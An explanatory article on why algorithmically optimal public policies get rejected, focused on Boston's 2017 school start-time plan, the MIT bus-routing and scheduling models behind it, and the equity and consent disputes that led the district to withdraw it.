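# When optimal algorithmic public policies are rejected by the people they serve

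## What makes a policy optimal, and what it means to reject one

On 6 December 2017, Boston's School Committee unanimously adopted new school start times produced by an algorithm, and Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew them sixteen days later, according to Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*. In a letter to families, reproduced in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, Chang maintained that the schedule "would achieve our goal of supporting academic success for all ages" but said he was dropping it because it disrupted family life more than the district had intended.

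Governments use algorithms to set school timetables, assign pupils to schools, screen people who apply for welfare and draw electoral and school districts. Some of these plans did well on every measure their designers chose, but officials abandoned them after the people affected objected. "Optimal" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech, so the rejection of an optimal plan doesn't necessarily show that the public was unreasonable or the mathematics was wrong, though either may be true in a given case.

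### Scores, weights and constraints

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) uses a small example from San Francisco. Ten schools, with 5,857 pupils in total, must each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. (US districts also call a start time a "bell time".) This gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible timetables, far more than any parent or principal could look through.

The principal in the example has two goals. The first is to have as few pupils as possible in the busiest of the three start-time slots, because buses cost less when schools start at different times and one bus can serve several of them in a morning. The second is to keep the average change from the present timetable small, because families dislike upheaval. The principal gives the first goal twice the weight of the second, and also requires that Everett Middle School not start at 7:50.

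An objective function is the formula that gives each possible plan a score, which the algorithm then maximises or minimises. Here it could be

score = 2 × P + C

where P is the number of pupils in the busiest slot, in hundreds, C is the average change in minutes, and a lower score is better. The 2 is a weight, the number that says how much one goal counts against another. The rule about Everett is a constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, whatever its score. It rules out a third of the timetables and leaves 39,366.

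An invented example shows how the weight can decide which timetable is optimal. Timetable A puts 2,000 pupils in the busiest slot and moves schools by 35 minutes on average. Counting pupils in hundreds, with a weight of 2, it scores 2 × 20 + 35 = 75. Timetable B puts 2,600 pupils in the busiest slot and moves schools by 20 minutes, so it scores 2 × 26 + 20 = 72, which is better because lower scores are preferred. If the weight is 3, A scores 95 and B scores 98, so A is better, although nothing about the schools, buses or families has changed. The units also act as a weight, so counting pupils in tens instead of hundreds makes A better even with the original weight of 2.

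Another timetable might have 2,700 pupils in the busiest slot and an average change of 25 minutes. It would be worse than B on both goals, so no choice of weights could make it the best. If no other timetable beats A or B in this way, both are on the Pareto frontier, the set of plans in which no goal can improve unless another gets worse. Computation can find the frontier, but choosing a plan from it requires a judgement about which goal matters more.

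Real policies have frontiers of this kind. In *School choice in San Francisco*, the economist Alvin Roth (2026) quotes the findings of Lo, Mentzer and colleagues, who have worked with the city's school district since 2019 on rules for assigning pupils to schools. Among the policies compared, none beat another on every count. If families could choose only within a zone, and schools reserved some seats, pupils stayed close to home and fewer minority pupils were concentrated in high-poverty schools, but families had less choice. Choice across the whole city, with reserved seats and priority by distance, could cut segregation further, but would make it harder for families to predict where their child would go.

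P and C are also proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something harder to measure: the cost of the buses in one case, the disruption to families in the other. An average is a forgiving proxy. If one school moves by ninety minutes and nine stay put, the average change is nine minutes, exactly as it would be if all ten moved by nine. Aaron Schecter, who studies automation at the University of Georgia, gave a harsher example to the Associated Press reporters Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023), in *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids*. A long walk to a bus stop can be "algorithmically correct", because it satisfies the objectives and constraints, while no parent wants a child to make that walk at 6 a.m. (Schecter had not evaluated the software in question, so this is a point about such algorithms in general.)

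"Optimal", then, means best by the chosen score among the plans the model can represent. The ten-school model cannot represent an 8:30 start or a timetable that comes with free afternoon care. The score also reflects somebody's view of what is good. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) cites Hitzig's argument about the algorithms that match pupils to schools. Their ideal is that every pupil gets a first-choice school, which economists often present as objectively optimal even though it is one of many ways to share out places.

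Few people can write down what they want as a formula, and even fewer get it right the first time. Drossman and colleagues generated nearly 3,500 conversations between a language model that solved the timetable problem and other language models that played stakeholders with fixed preferences. A single exchange produced the best timetable for the stakeholder 17% of the time, even when the stakeholder tried to explain everything at the start. A longer conversation did so 65% of the time. These stakeholders were simulated, so the figures may not hold for real ones, but they support the case for interactive optimization, in which decision-makers see solutions, change goals or constraints, and have the algorithm solve again. San Francisco used this approach when it changed the start times of all 133 of its schools in 2021. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes that case, which makes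 a useful contrast with Boston.

### Who gains and who loses

A plan on the Pareto frontier can still leave many people worse off than they are today, because the frontier compares plans by how well they meet goals, not by how each person fares. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Such reforms would win unanimous support, as Feldman notes in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, but they are rare.

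Economists mostly use a weaker test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Suppose a new timetable is worth $300 a year to each of 1,000 families and costs each of 200 other families $900. The change passes because the gains total $300,000 and the losses $180,000. If every winner paid $200, each loser would receive $1,000 and everybody would be better off. But the change still passes if nobody pays and the 200 families each lose $900.

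Wight's *The Ethics Behind Efficiency* (2017) says that assessments of public policy usually apply this second test, but argues that it is ethically palatable only where a society already has basic institutions of justice, transparency and accountability. Nearly all the plans in the cases below are at most Kaldor-Hicks improvements. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) reported that the new times would have saved the school district up to $15 million, while parents of young children protested that earlier dismissal would shift the cost of after-school programmes onto them. For the plan to be a Pareto improvement, the district would have had to compensate for those costs and for the losses that have no price.

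The words "at most" are there because a policy can benefit most people and still fail the Kaldor-Hicks test. Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab, who first opposed the Boston plan and later defended it, judged it "much better for the majority of people" in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*. That may well be right, but the test requires total gains to exceed total losses, and small gains for a majority can add up to less than large losses for a minority.

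Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the present arrangement because it is the present one, can lead people to reject a change even when they would lose nothing by it. To an observer, this can look the same as a well-founded objection. Telling them apart requires evidence about what the people who object would lose.

### Legitimacy and consent

Families can also object to a plan that would leave them no worse off, because they think nobody had the right to impose it. Legitimacy is the moral right of a public body to make a decision and expect people to comply with it. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or decision-maker is legitimate, and it is what surveys measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates the first, normative concept from the second, descriptive one, which it traces to the sociologist Max Weber. A crowd at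 a school committee meeting is good evidence that perceived legitimacy is low, but it takes a further argument to show that the decision lacks legitimacy.

People respond partly to procedural justice, the fairness they see in how officials reached a decision, apart from its result. In 2022, the school board in Louisville, Kentucky, approved a new system for assigning pupils to schools, but staff did not tell the board clearly enough that the system would also require new start times. Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout the result of sprawling central office* (2024) reports the auditors' objection that presenting the start times as a consequence of an earlier vote took away "the right to make a considered decision" from the board and the public. Because the auditors were objecting to the process, their complaint would apply even if the start times had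 been excellent.

Consent is agreement by the people affected, and it matters what they have agreed to. They may agree to a goal, such as later school start times for teenagers. They may agree to a procedure, as when a family enters a school lottery and accepts the draw before knowing the result. Or they may agree to a particular outcome, such as a 7:15 start at their local school.

Boston shows how much agreeing to a goal can differ from accepting the plan it produces. In *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin set out the method behind the city's plan and hoped it would let leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed on by the community". That would be consent to a goal, and the timetable that followed changed start times at 105 of the city's 125 schools, according to WBUR (2017). In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political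 Process*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Ellen Goodman suggests that some parents may have accepted earlier elementary starts in principle until they saw a school move from 9:30 to 7:15. The district had held 17 community meetings, but attending a meeting about priorities does not commit anyone to whatever timetable those priorities produce.

### Four kinds of rejection

Protest can make officials withdraw a plan they still have the power to carry out, as happened in Boston. It shows how strongly the protesters feel, but people who like a plan have less reason to turn up. Ito suspected that the families who were happy with Boston's new schedule had paid less attention.

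An elected board can reject a plan by vote. In December 2018 San Francisco's Board of Education called for replacing the algorithm that had assigned the city's pupils to schools since 2011. Robertson and colleagues report that parents found the process opaque and unpredictable, and that many schools had become more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them. But an elected board does not always side with the people it serves. In October 2026 the board voted 5–2 to move to neighbourhood-based assignment, although parents had given more support to an alternative that kept more choice (Maxwell, 2026, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*). The city's school district has scheduled the final vote for 13 April 2027 (SFUSD, 2026).

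A court can strike down a policy even if no majority opposes it, because judges decide whether it is lawful, regardless of how well it scores. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud, because the law authorizing it violated the right to private life.

Finally, an agency can abandon a plan that fails in use, even if nobody dislikes its aims. Columbus, Ohio, began running bus routes designed by the company AlphaRoute in autumn 2022. Loller and colleagues found that it returned to its old software in the middle of the school year, mainly because staff could not adjust the routes quickly.

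| Plan | Who rejected it | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Boston start times, 2017 | Parents, staff and city councillors protested; the superintendent withdrew the plan | Disruption to families, cost of after-school care |
| San Francisco pupil assignment, in use from 2011 | Board of Education, by vote in 2018 | Opaque and unpredictable; schools more segregated |
| San Francisco school zones, approved in 2020 | The district did not introduce them on schedule; the board voted for a neighbourhood system in 2026 | "District circumstances", then a wish for a guaranteed place near home |
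| Columbus bus routes, 2022 | The school district, mid-year | Staff could not adjust the routes quickly |
| Louisville bus routes and start times, 2023 | The district closed schools to re-evaluate the plan | Children stranded or home late at night |
| SyRI, Netherlands | A court, in 2020 | Violation of the right to private life |
| Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model | The city government, after a pilot | Bias in the model's results |

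The San Francisco zones don't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. The board approved them, but the district announced in SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) that it would not introduce them for 2026–27 as planned. Eighteen months later the board began pursuing a different approach.

Some of these plans were technically strong, and others only appeared to be. The Boston project that produced the school start times also produced a bus routing plan, which the district adopted. It eliminated nearly 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. The proposed start times also met the district's goals. The Regulatory Review reports that about 54% of pupils in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., whereas under the existing schedule that hour was the most common slot only among white pupils, at 39%.

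Louisville's routes came from AlphaRoute, a company Bertsimas had co-founded. According to the audit that Louisville Public Media describes, the company left out thousands of pupils' stops, including those for almost two entire schools. It allowed 30 seconds for pupils to get off at each stop, although a district employee had answered "60?" when it asked for the right figure. A good score on inputs like these does little to show that the routes were optimal, so the anger of Louisville's parents is poor evidence that people reject optimal policies. Boston is the harder case because its algorithm delivered most of what the officials had asked for.

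## How Boston's algorithms chose bus routes and school start times

Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of MIT built two algorithms for Boston's plan. One draws bus routes for a given set of start times. The other chooses the start times, using the first to estimate how many buses each choice would require.

### Why start times affect the cost of buses

A Boston school bus carries pupils for only one school at a time, so staggering start times can save many buses. Suppose three schools need ten buses each. If all three start at 8:30, the district must run thirty buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and a bus can finish each run within the hour, the same ten buses can serve all three.

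This is why the district could not simply give families their preferred start time. Parents and staff who answered a district survey mostly preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, according to Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), but starting every school then would have been extremely expensive. Ito writes that Boston had looked for decades for a better schedule that would not triple its costs. In 2016 the district already spent $120 million to carry nearly 30,000 pupils to about 230 schools on 650 buses, according to The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*.

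INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* reports that in 2016 a new start time at a single school unexpectedly added more than $1 million to the busing bill. A team of ten drew the routes by hand, which took about two months of overtime, so staff had no practical way to estimate the cost of a new timetable before adopting it. Boston had last set its start times in 1990, in three tiers that were supposed to rotate every five years. The rotation never happened, and most schools kept their 1990 times.

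Boston still staggers its school start times. Almost all schools now begin at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that most buses can make three runs each morning, according to the City of Boston's *Next Steps to Build on Boston Public Schools Transportation Progress Announcement* (2025).

### How the routing algorithm works

In April 2017 the district opened a competition to design bus routes, and published its routing rules and the approximate addresses of its pupils. The MIT team won with an algorithm called BiRD (Bi-objective Routing Decomposition). In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) explain how it splits the problem into steps.

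BiRD first assigns pupils to bus stops. Each pupil has a list of acceptable stops, which can depend on the pupil's age and on whether the walk crosses a main road. A pupil who needs a door-to-door pickup has only one stop on the list. For each school, the algorithm minimises

number of stops + β × total walking distance

where β is a weight. A large β sends pupils to the nearest stop. A small β makes some of them walk further, so that the bus stops less often. When the team tested this on computer-generated districts, it could shorten the average walk by more than a quarter while adding no more than one or two stops per school.

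The next step builds routes for one school at a time. The algorithm picks a stop at random and keeps adding whichever remaining stop gives the shortest trip, until the bus is full or the ride becomes too long. Then it starts another trip. Repeating this many times with different random choices produces a large pool of possible trips. From the pool the algorithm selects trips that together reach every stop, minimising

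λ × number of trips + total time pupils spend on the bus.

A high λ gives a few long trips, and a low λ gives more trips but shorter ones.

The model uses driving times from Google Maps and treats them as fixed and known, although Boston's traffic varies unpredictably. To leave a margin for error, the team required buses to reach school 10 or 15 minutes before the first lesson, even where unloading might take only three minutes.

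BiRD's main innovation is to keep several sets of routes, called scenarios, for each school instead of choosing one straight away. It produces them by varying λ, so they lie at different points on the Pareto frontier between the number of buses and the average riding time.

An invented example shows why this helps. Northside School starts at 7:30 and needs three buses. Southside School starts at 8:30, and its pupils could travel in two trips of 60 minutes or three trips of 40 minutes. If Southside were planned alone, the two longer trips would be better because they need fewer buses. But a bus that has unloaded at Northside by 7:35 and driven ten minutes to Southside's first stop has only 45 minutes left, which is enough for a 40-minute trip but not a 60-minute one. The two schools therefore need five buses in total if Southside uses the longer trips, but only three if it uses the shorter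 ones. Route Fifty (2019) describes the best solution as the one that "most effectively recycles buses on paths to multiple schools".

The algorithm therefore selects one scenario for each school, considering all schools at once. It represents the district as a network in which each bus follows a path from the yard, through one trip and any later trips it can reach in time, and back to the yard. Every trip in the selected scenarios must lie on exactly one path, and the algorithm minimizes the number of paths. For a district of 200 schools with five scenarios each, the problem has about two million variables, and commercial software can solve it exactly in less than two hours.

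Finally, BiRD creates an itinerary for each bus, accounting for the bus's type (only one of Boston's four types could carry wheelchairs) and the yard where it is parked overnight. It plans the morning and afternoon together at this stage because the district has to own enough buses for the busier of the two.

### What the new routes achieved

The team compared BiRD with earlier methods on 32 published test problems and 20 larger ones that the team generated. BiRD matched or beat the other methods on all but one problem. On average, it needed 4% fewer buses on the published problems and 12% fewer on the larger ones.

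Nearly all of the gain came from keeping more than one scenario. In 100 computer-generated districts, using two scenarios per school instead of one reduced the number of buses by 20%, and further scenarios added little. On the team's larger problems, BiRD averaged 304 buses with a single scenario per school, compared with 280 for an older method and 244 for the full version of BiRD.

These comparisons show that BiRD is better than its rivals, but not that its routes are the best possible. Bertsimas and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee an optimal solution. The software solves some steps exactly, but solving them one after another can miss a better overall plan, and nobody has a good estimate of the fewest buses a large district would need.

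The staff's manual routes used 650 buses. The BiRD algorithm found a solution with 530, an 18% reduction that the team valued at $10 million to $15 million a year. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year, to make the transition smoother. The team estimated that this saved about $5 million, the top of the range reported elsewhere, and the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. INFORMS calls this the largest cut to the bus fleet in the district's history.

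The algorithm could route 25,000 pupils in 30 minutes, a job that took staff 3,000 hours. In 2019, the algorithm's third year of use, the district ran it each summer to make a master schedule, but staff still adjusted the routes by hand during the year, Will Eger of Boston Public Schools told Route Fifty. The speed mattered most for choosing school start times, because the district could now find out what a new timetable would cost.

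### How the model chooses start times

Even at 30 minutes each, there were too many possible timetables to try them all. The local reporter Seth Daniel put the number at 1.8 × 10⁵⁷, while a Boston Globe article quoted in The Regulatory Review put it at 10¹²⁰. Both figures fit a district of 120 schools, with three possible start times per school for the first (3¹²⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁵⁷) and ten for the second (10¹²⁰).

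The team therefore needed a proxy for the cost of buses that a computer could calculate without drawing new routes for each timetable. It based the proxy on scores for pairs of trips, with lower scores representing lower costs. A pair scores −1 if one bus can finish the first trip and begin the second with no wasted time. The score rises steadily to 0 as the wasted time grows to some maximum, and it is also 0 if one bus cannot do both trips. With a maximum of 30 minutes, for example, a pair with 15 minutes of wasted time scores −0.5.

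Adding up the scores for all the trips of two schools gives a total score for that pair of schools at a given pair of start times. With 125 schools and ten start times, there are 775,000 such totals, which a computer can calculate once and then look up. This proxy tended to leave too few schools at the early and late ends of the morning, which increased the number of buses, so the team added a reward for spreading start times out.

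Choosing the timetable then becomes what mathematicians call a generalized quadratic assignment problem. Each school S must receive one start time t, and the aim is to minimise

Σ a(S, t) + Σ b(S, t, S′, t′).

Here a(S, t) is the cost of starting school S at time t, and the first sum covers all schools. The second sum covers pairs of schools, and b is the cost of starting one school at time t and the other at time t′. "Quadratic" refers to the second sum, in which each cost depends on two choices at once.

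Many policy goals fit the first sum. To discourage early starts for teenagers, the district can attach a high cost to any time before 8:00 at each high school. Other goals need the second sum because they involve pairs of schools. For example, Boston did not want large neighbouring high schools to finish at the same time and send all their pupils to the same public transport stops. Fairness between two groups of schools also needs the second sum, because the model measures it as the square of the difference between the groups' average costs, which multiplies the costs of different schools together.

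Each goal has its own set of costs, and the objective function is the weighted sum of those costs. The district chooses the goals and the weights.

Even some small problems of this kind are too hard to solve exactly, so the team used local search. The computer starts with some timetable, picks a few schools at random, and finds the best times for those schools while holding all the others fixed. It repeats this with new random picks until the timetable stops improving. Changing one school at a time worked nearly as well as changing many, provided the computer ran the search several times from different starting points and kept the best result. In the resulting timetable, changing any single school's time would not improve the score, but changing two or more together might.

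Optimising school start times could save many buses. In one computer-generated district, spreading routes evenly over three start times required 151 buses, while optimising the choice among the same three times required 136. For Boston, Bertsimas and colleagues found a timetable that needed 450 buses, compared with 530 for the best routes under the existing start times.

### How the district chose its goals

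At first the district considered satisfying parents directly. In autumn 2016 it asked parents and school staff to rate start times at 15-minute intervals from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. The team turned the ratings into a satisfaction score for each timetable, counting parents' ratings twice as much as staff's.

Each extra point on this score could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Parents disagreed within schools as well as between them. At Boston Renaissance, which started at 7:30, only 17% of parents named that time as their favourite, but no other time had broad support either. The survey was also an imperfect guide to the city's preferences, because schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates.

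The district concluded that every start time would have supporters and critics at every school, and turned to broader aims on which it thought people could agree. Its consultation produced four:

- have as many high-school pupils as possible start after 8:00;
- have as few elementary pupils as possible finish after 4:00;
- give priority to schools where many pupils have special educational needs;
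- save money on buses and spend it in classrooms.

The district also wanted to pursue all four equitably, and it had reason to think the existing timetable was unfair. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods started later, and economically disadvantaged high-school pupils were more likely than others to start before 7:30. The policy that the School Committee passed had much the same priorities, plus before- and after-school programmes, according to a letter from the superintendent that state senator Will Brownsberger published in *Boston School Hours* (2017).

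The list of goals did not include limiting how much a family's day would change. The omission was deliberate. The Regulatory Review reports that school administrators told the committee the chosen goals had taken priority over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system". The survey did not measure this disruption either, because it asked which start times people liked. A parent who would be content with either 7:30 or 9:30 might still have arranged a job and childcare around one of them.

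### What the chosen plan would have done

The team and the district explored tens of thousands of combinations of goals. The team found that Boston could greatly reduce early starts for teenagers and late finishes for young children with few or no extra buses. Under the plan the district chose, the share of high-school pupils starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%.

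The plan would probably have saved money, but estimates of how much differ by a factor of more than three. Bertsimas and colleagues give up to $18 million for classrooms, and The Regulatory Review gives up to $15 million a year. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, which the team wrote with school officials, estimates $12 million a year on top of what the new routes had already saved. The routes had saved $5 million, which brings the total to $17 million, so the highest estimate may include both. But the figures given at public meetings in December 2017 were only $5 million to $10 million for new routes and start times together, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *At BPS bell time meetings, pleas for compassion and incorporating feedback*.

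The results for pupils also look less impressive in detail, because the first two goals only count how many pupils are on each side of a cutoff time. An elementary school that finished at any time before 4:00, even 1:15, would have fully met its goal. Daniel lists the changes for schools that Charlestown children attended. Harvard-Kent Elementary would have met the goal by finishing at 3:55 instead of 4:10, but its principal had hoped to start at 8:30 or 8:45 and got 9:15. The Eliot School would have finished at 3:55 instead of 3:00. Its families were unhappy, but by the district's measure nothing had got worse, since both times are before 4:00.

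Other changes were large and clearly in line with the medical evidence on teenagers' sleep. Charlestown High would have started at 8:30 a.m. instead of 7:30. Its principal welcomed this because many of his pupils had to catch a bus around 5:30.

Across the district, the median change in start time was one hour.

### What a weight on disruption would have changed

Leaving a goal out of an objective function gives it a weight of zero. A small invented example shows what this can do. Plan P needs 10 buses and causes 90 units of disruption. Plan Q needs 14 buses and causes 30. If w is the weight on disruption and a lower score is better, then

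score of P = 10 + 90w
score of Q = 14 + 30w.

When w is zero, P wins because its score of 10 is lower than Q's 14. The scores are equal when 60w = 4, or w = 1/15. Above that value, Q wins. If w is 1/10, for example, P scores 19 and Q scores 17.

A weight of 1/15 means that the district would run one more bus to avoid 15 units of disruption. Boston's first-year savings work out to about $100,000 a bus, so Q would cost roughly $400,000 a year more than P. Officials might reasonably decide that this is too much to pay for 60 fewer units of disruption, but setting w to zero leaves disruption out of the comparison entirely, so P would win even if it caused 9,000 units.

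The Boston model could easily have included such a term. Bertsimas and colleagues list limiting change from current start times among the possible goals they explored with the district. This goal fits the first sum in the formula, which can give each school a penalty for any time other than its current one. The district can choose how the penalty grows with the size of the change. If it grows with the square of the change, moving one school by two hours adds twice the penalty of moving two schools by an hour each, so the algorithm avoids the most extreme changes first. Ito notes that the team could also have used constraints to limit outliers such as schools that finished at 1:30.

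No weighting of the model's goals could have avoided disruption. Nearly three-quarters of high-school pupils started before 8:00, so reducing early starts alone required many schools to change their times. Officials said that to meet their aims "the majority of schools and students must change their bell times". Ellen Goodman, in The Regulatory Review, thinks a new run of the model that favoured stability might have won more support but would have been somewhat less equitable. The algorithm was well suited to calculating how much equity would be lost and how many buses would be needed. After the protests, Bertsimas and colleagues wrote that the families' concerns were legitimate and that the model could include them as further goals.

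The district had been more cautious with the bus routes than it was with the start times. It removed 50 buses, although the algorithm had shown that it could remove 120, and gave up at least half of the possible first-year savings to keep the transition smooth. The new start times were due to take effect across the city all at once in autumn 2018, nine months after families first saw them.

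## Why Boston families rejected the new start times

On 6 December 2017, the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy on school start times that was essentially a list of goals. Families learned their schools' new start times the next evening, when the district published the timetable.

By then the district had been asking for people's views for more than a year. The survey it launched in autumn 2016 drew over 10,000 responses, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back*. NBC Boston reports more than 16,000 responses from residents and staff over 18 months.

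### Sixteen days in December

A petition against the timetable appeared that Thursday night. It had more than 4,500 signatures by Sunday morning and eventually nearly 9,000. On 13 December hundreds of angry parents packed a School Committee meeting, and some committee members wanted to reopen a decision they had made without dissent a week earlier, according to the Boston Herald's *School committee members call for board to ‘revisit’ bell times* (2017). About 80 people testified against the plan.

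The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, condemned the plan on 14 December together with two other groups. The next day Superintendent Chang told families that the district still thought its policy was sound, but would reconsider the times and settle them in mid-January. The district arranged ten public meetings for 18–21 December, and Chang dropped the timetable on 22 December.

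Parents could not vote the School Committee out, because the mayor appointed all seven members. WGBH's *Boston School Committee Debate Heats Up* (2018) describes how the dispute revived calls for an elected committee, which the city had given up nearly 30 years before. City councillors had more leverage, and Michelle Wu, the council president, pledged to vote against the school budget if the proposed times went ahead. Universal Hub's *Start-time protesters greet mayor, Santa in West Roxbury* (2017) reports that her colleague Matt O'Malley made the same pledge at a Christmas-tree lighting where parents protested behind Mayor Marty Walsh. According to Scharfenberg's Boston Globe feature, *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer*, the failure later contributed to Chang's resignation.

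### What families objected to

The timetable would have changed the hours of 84% of the city's schools. Seventeen schools, mostly elementary and K-8, would have opened at least two hours earlier, and five would have opened at least two hours later. In the opinion piece *BPS Parent*, Karp, the father of a three-year-old at one of the affected schools, counted 29 elementary schools that would have started at 7:15, up from 6.

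An earlier start also means an earlier finish, which leaves working parents needing childcare. Mendell Elementary would have let its pupils out at 1:55 instead of 4:10. Patrick Banfield, an attorney with a five-year-old there, told WBUR that on his long working days the boy would have to be at school for 11 hours, and that after-school care could cost families thousands of dollars more. Another father told the TV station WHDH that a 2 o'clock dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* notes that care for two children from 3:25 to 6:00 at one YMCA already cost more than $700 a month. That was a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. A Mendell pupil would have needed another hour and a half of care every day.

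Families also worried about how early children would have to wake up. One mother complained that some schedules would get them up at 4 or 5 a.m., according to CBS News' *Boston Parents Voice Opposition To Plan For Earlier School Start Time*. Karp's daughter Lucy, who has trouble breathing and is fed through a tube, needed almost two hours to get ready. Her school, the Henderson, teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other pupils, and the plan moved its start from 8:30 to 7:15.

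The new start time baffled parents at the Henderson, because the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils. The way the model handled that promise may explain the assignment. Bertsimas and colleagues write that they optimised a preference score for schools with many special-education pupils. That made the promise one of several goals in the objective function, which could be outweighed by the others at any particular school. A constraint would have kept the Henderson out of the 7:15 slot whatever the effect on the buses.

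The plan also caused problems for families with children at different schools, because it moved start times later for older pupils and earlier for younger ones. Ellen Goodman writes in The Regulatory Review that some families faced 90 minutes of getting children out of the house and up to three bus schedules. Teenagers who finished later would also have had less time for jobs and sports, and some looked after younger siblings in the afternoon. The model could link the times of two schools, but none of the district's four main goals concerned siblings.

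Short notice was another reason for the opposition. The council that represents parents of special-education pupils heard about the policy two days before the announcement, according to Karp. Registration for the next school year was to open on 3 January, before the district had settled the times, so parents would have begun choosing schools without knowing their hours, though they could change their choice until 9 February. Wu argued that no school's start time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next, but the plan would have moved 22 schools by at least two hours.

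Many protesters blamed the algorithm. They carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets", and the Boston Education Justice Alliance called it "soul-less" in the Bay State Banner. The slogans reflected a practical complaint. The district's website suggested ways to cope, such as after-school programmes, letters to employers or a transfer to another school, but did not offer to reconsider any school's start time. Goodman thinks the district should have asked for a tool that let families see how a change for one school or neighbourhood would affect the rest.

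Distrust of algorithms can't have been the main reason families rejected the start times. The same MIT team's software had been routing Boston's buses since that autumn, and the district kept those routes when it dropped the new times. Families seem to have objected much more to the times themselves than to the use of an algorithm to set them.

### The dispute over equity

The old timetable favoured richer neighbourhoods. Bertsimas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 (where 1 is a perfect positive correlation) between a neighbourhood's median household income and the average start time of its elementary pupils. The district estimated that the new times would have given about 54% of pupils in each major racial group a start between 8 and 9 a.m., the popular slot.

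The NAACP branch, the East Boston Ecumenical Community Council and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice opposed the plan. In their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times* (Lawyers for Civil Rights), they welcomed later starts for high schools but gave separate figures for elementary pupils, which look much worse than the district's. More than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80% of Asian ones, would have started before 8 a.m. or after 9 a.m.

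Both sets of figures can be right, because the 54% includes high-school pupils, whose start times were improving. For example, if half of all pupils attend elementary schools, and a third of them and three-quarters of older pupils start between 8 and 9, the overall share is 54%. In *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times*, the parents' group QUEST read the district's analysis as showing that fewer pupils in each of the four largest racial groups would start between 8 and 9. Goodman reads it as showing that more pupils in each group would. Both readings can be right only if QUEST was referring to younger children.

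The groups' deeper objection would apply even if every group of families had received the same times. They argued that parents of colour are more likely to have low-wage jobs with fixed hours and less able to pay for care when school ends at 1:15 or 1:55, so distributing the changes equally would not make them equitable. The district had conceded part of this in its own equity statement, which recognised that change might be especially hard for lower-income families, as Goodman notes in the first part of her essay for The Regulatory Review.

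A model based only on school times can miss differences in how much those times cost families. Suppose a 1:55 dismissal costs a typical family in one group $50 a month, because a parent can rearrange some working hours, and costs a typical family in another group $350. If half of each group gets that dismissal, a measure based only on times would show no difference between the groups, even though the average burden is $25 in the first and $175 in the second. The Boston model could have assigned different costs to the same start time for different families, but someone would have had to estimate them.

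Bertsimas and colleagues say in their technical appendix that the survey left it unclear whether households at different incomes wanted different times for their younger children because of their work schedules. The civil-rights groups' argument depended on this, and the district didn't have the answer when it published the timetable. The groups' claim about low-wage work is plausible, and the district's figures don't refute it.

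### Who answered and who protested

The team's correction for small samples could not make up for the survey's low response at schools with more disadvantaged pupils. It added three imaginary parents to every school's responses, each with the average preferences of all parents who had answered. This made little difference at a school where 60 parents replied, but at a school where only three replied, half of the parents' score came from the city-wide average, which leaned towards the preferences of parents at better-off schools.

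The protesters were unrepresentative in a similar way. When the designers met Ito in early 2018, they showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where about 15% of families are white. The designers had also noticed that most critics came from wealthier parts of the city. This was a fair reason to doubt that the protesters represented Boston families, but it was weak evidence of what the absent families wanted. The organisations representing some of those families, including the NAACP branch and the East Boston council, opposed the plan.

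Many high-school pupils and their parents, however, celebrated the new times online, and one Henderson mother told WBUR she was "psyched" that her three children would be home earlier. Attachment to the status quo can't explain the complaint at Kilmer Elementary in West Roxbury, where parents were upset that their school would keep its 9:30 to 4:00 schedule.

### Competing explanations

Ito thinks people misunderstood the plan. He helped edit an opinion piece criticising it, which the Boston Globe ran on the day Chang withdrew the times, but he changed his mind after meeting the designers. He now believes that people who understood what the algorithm was optimising would have agreed the new schedule was better on the whole. There is some truth in this, since few parents had realised that starting high schools later would mean sending younger children to school earlier, according to Scharfenberg.

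But many of the protesters knew about the main goal and shared it. Five city councillors wrote that they were pleased about the later high-school times and objected only to achieving them by making elementary pupils worse off. Ito's own comparison also suggests that people can understand a trade-off and still refuse to be the ones it harms. He cites research in which people approved of a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passenger to save many pedestrians, but would not buy one.

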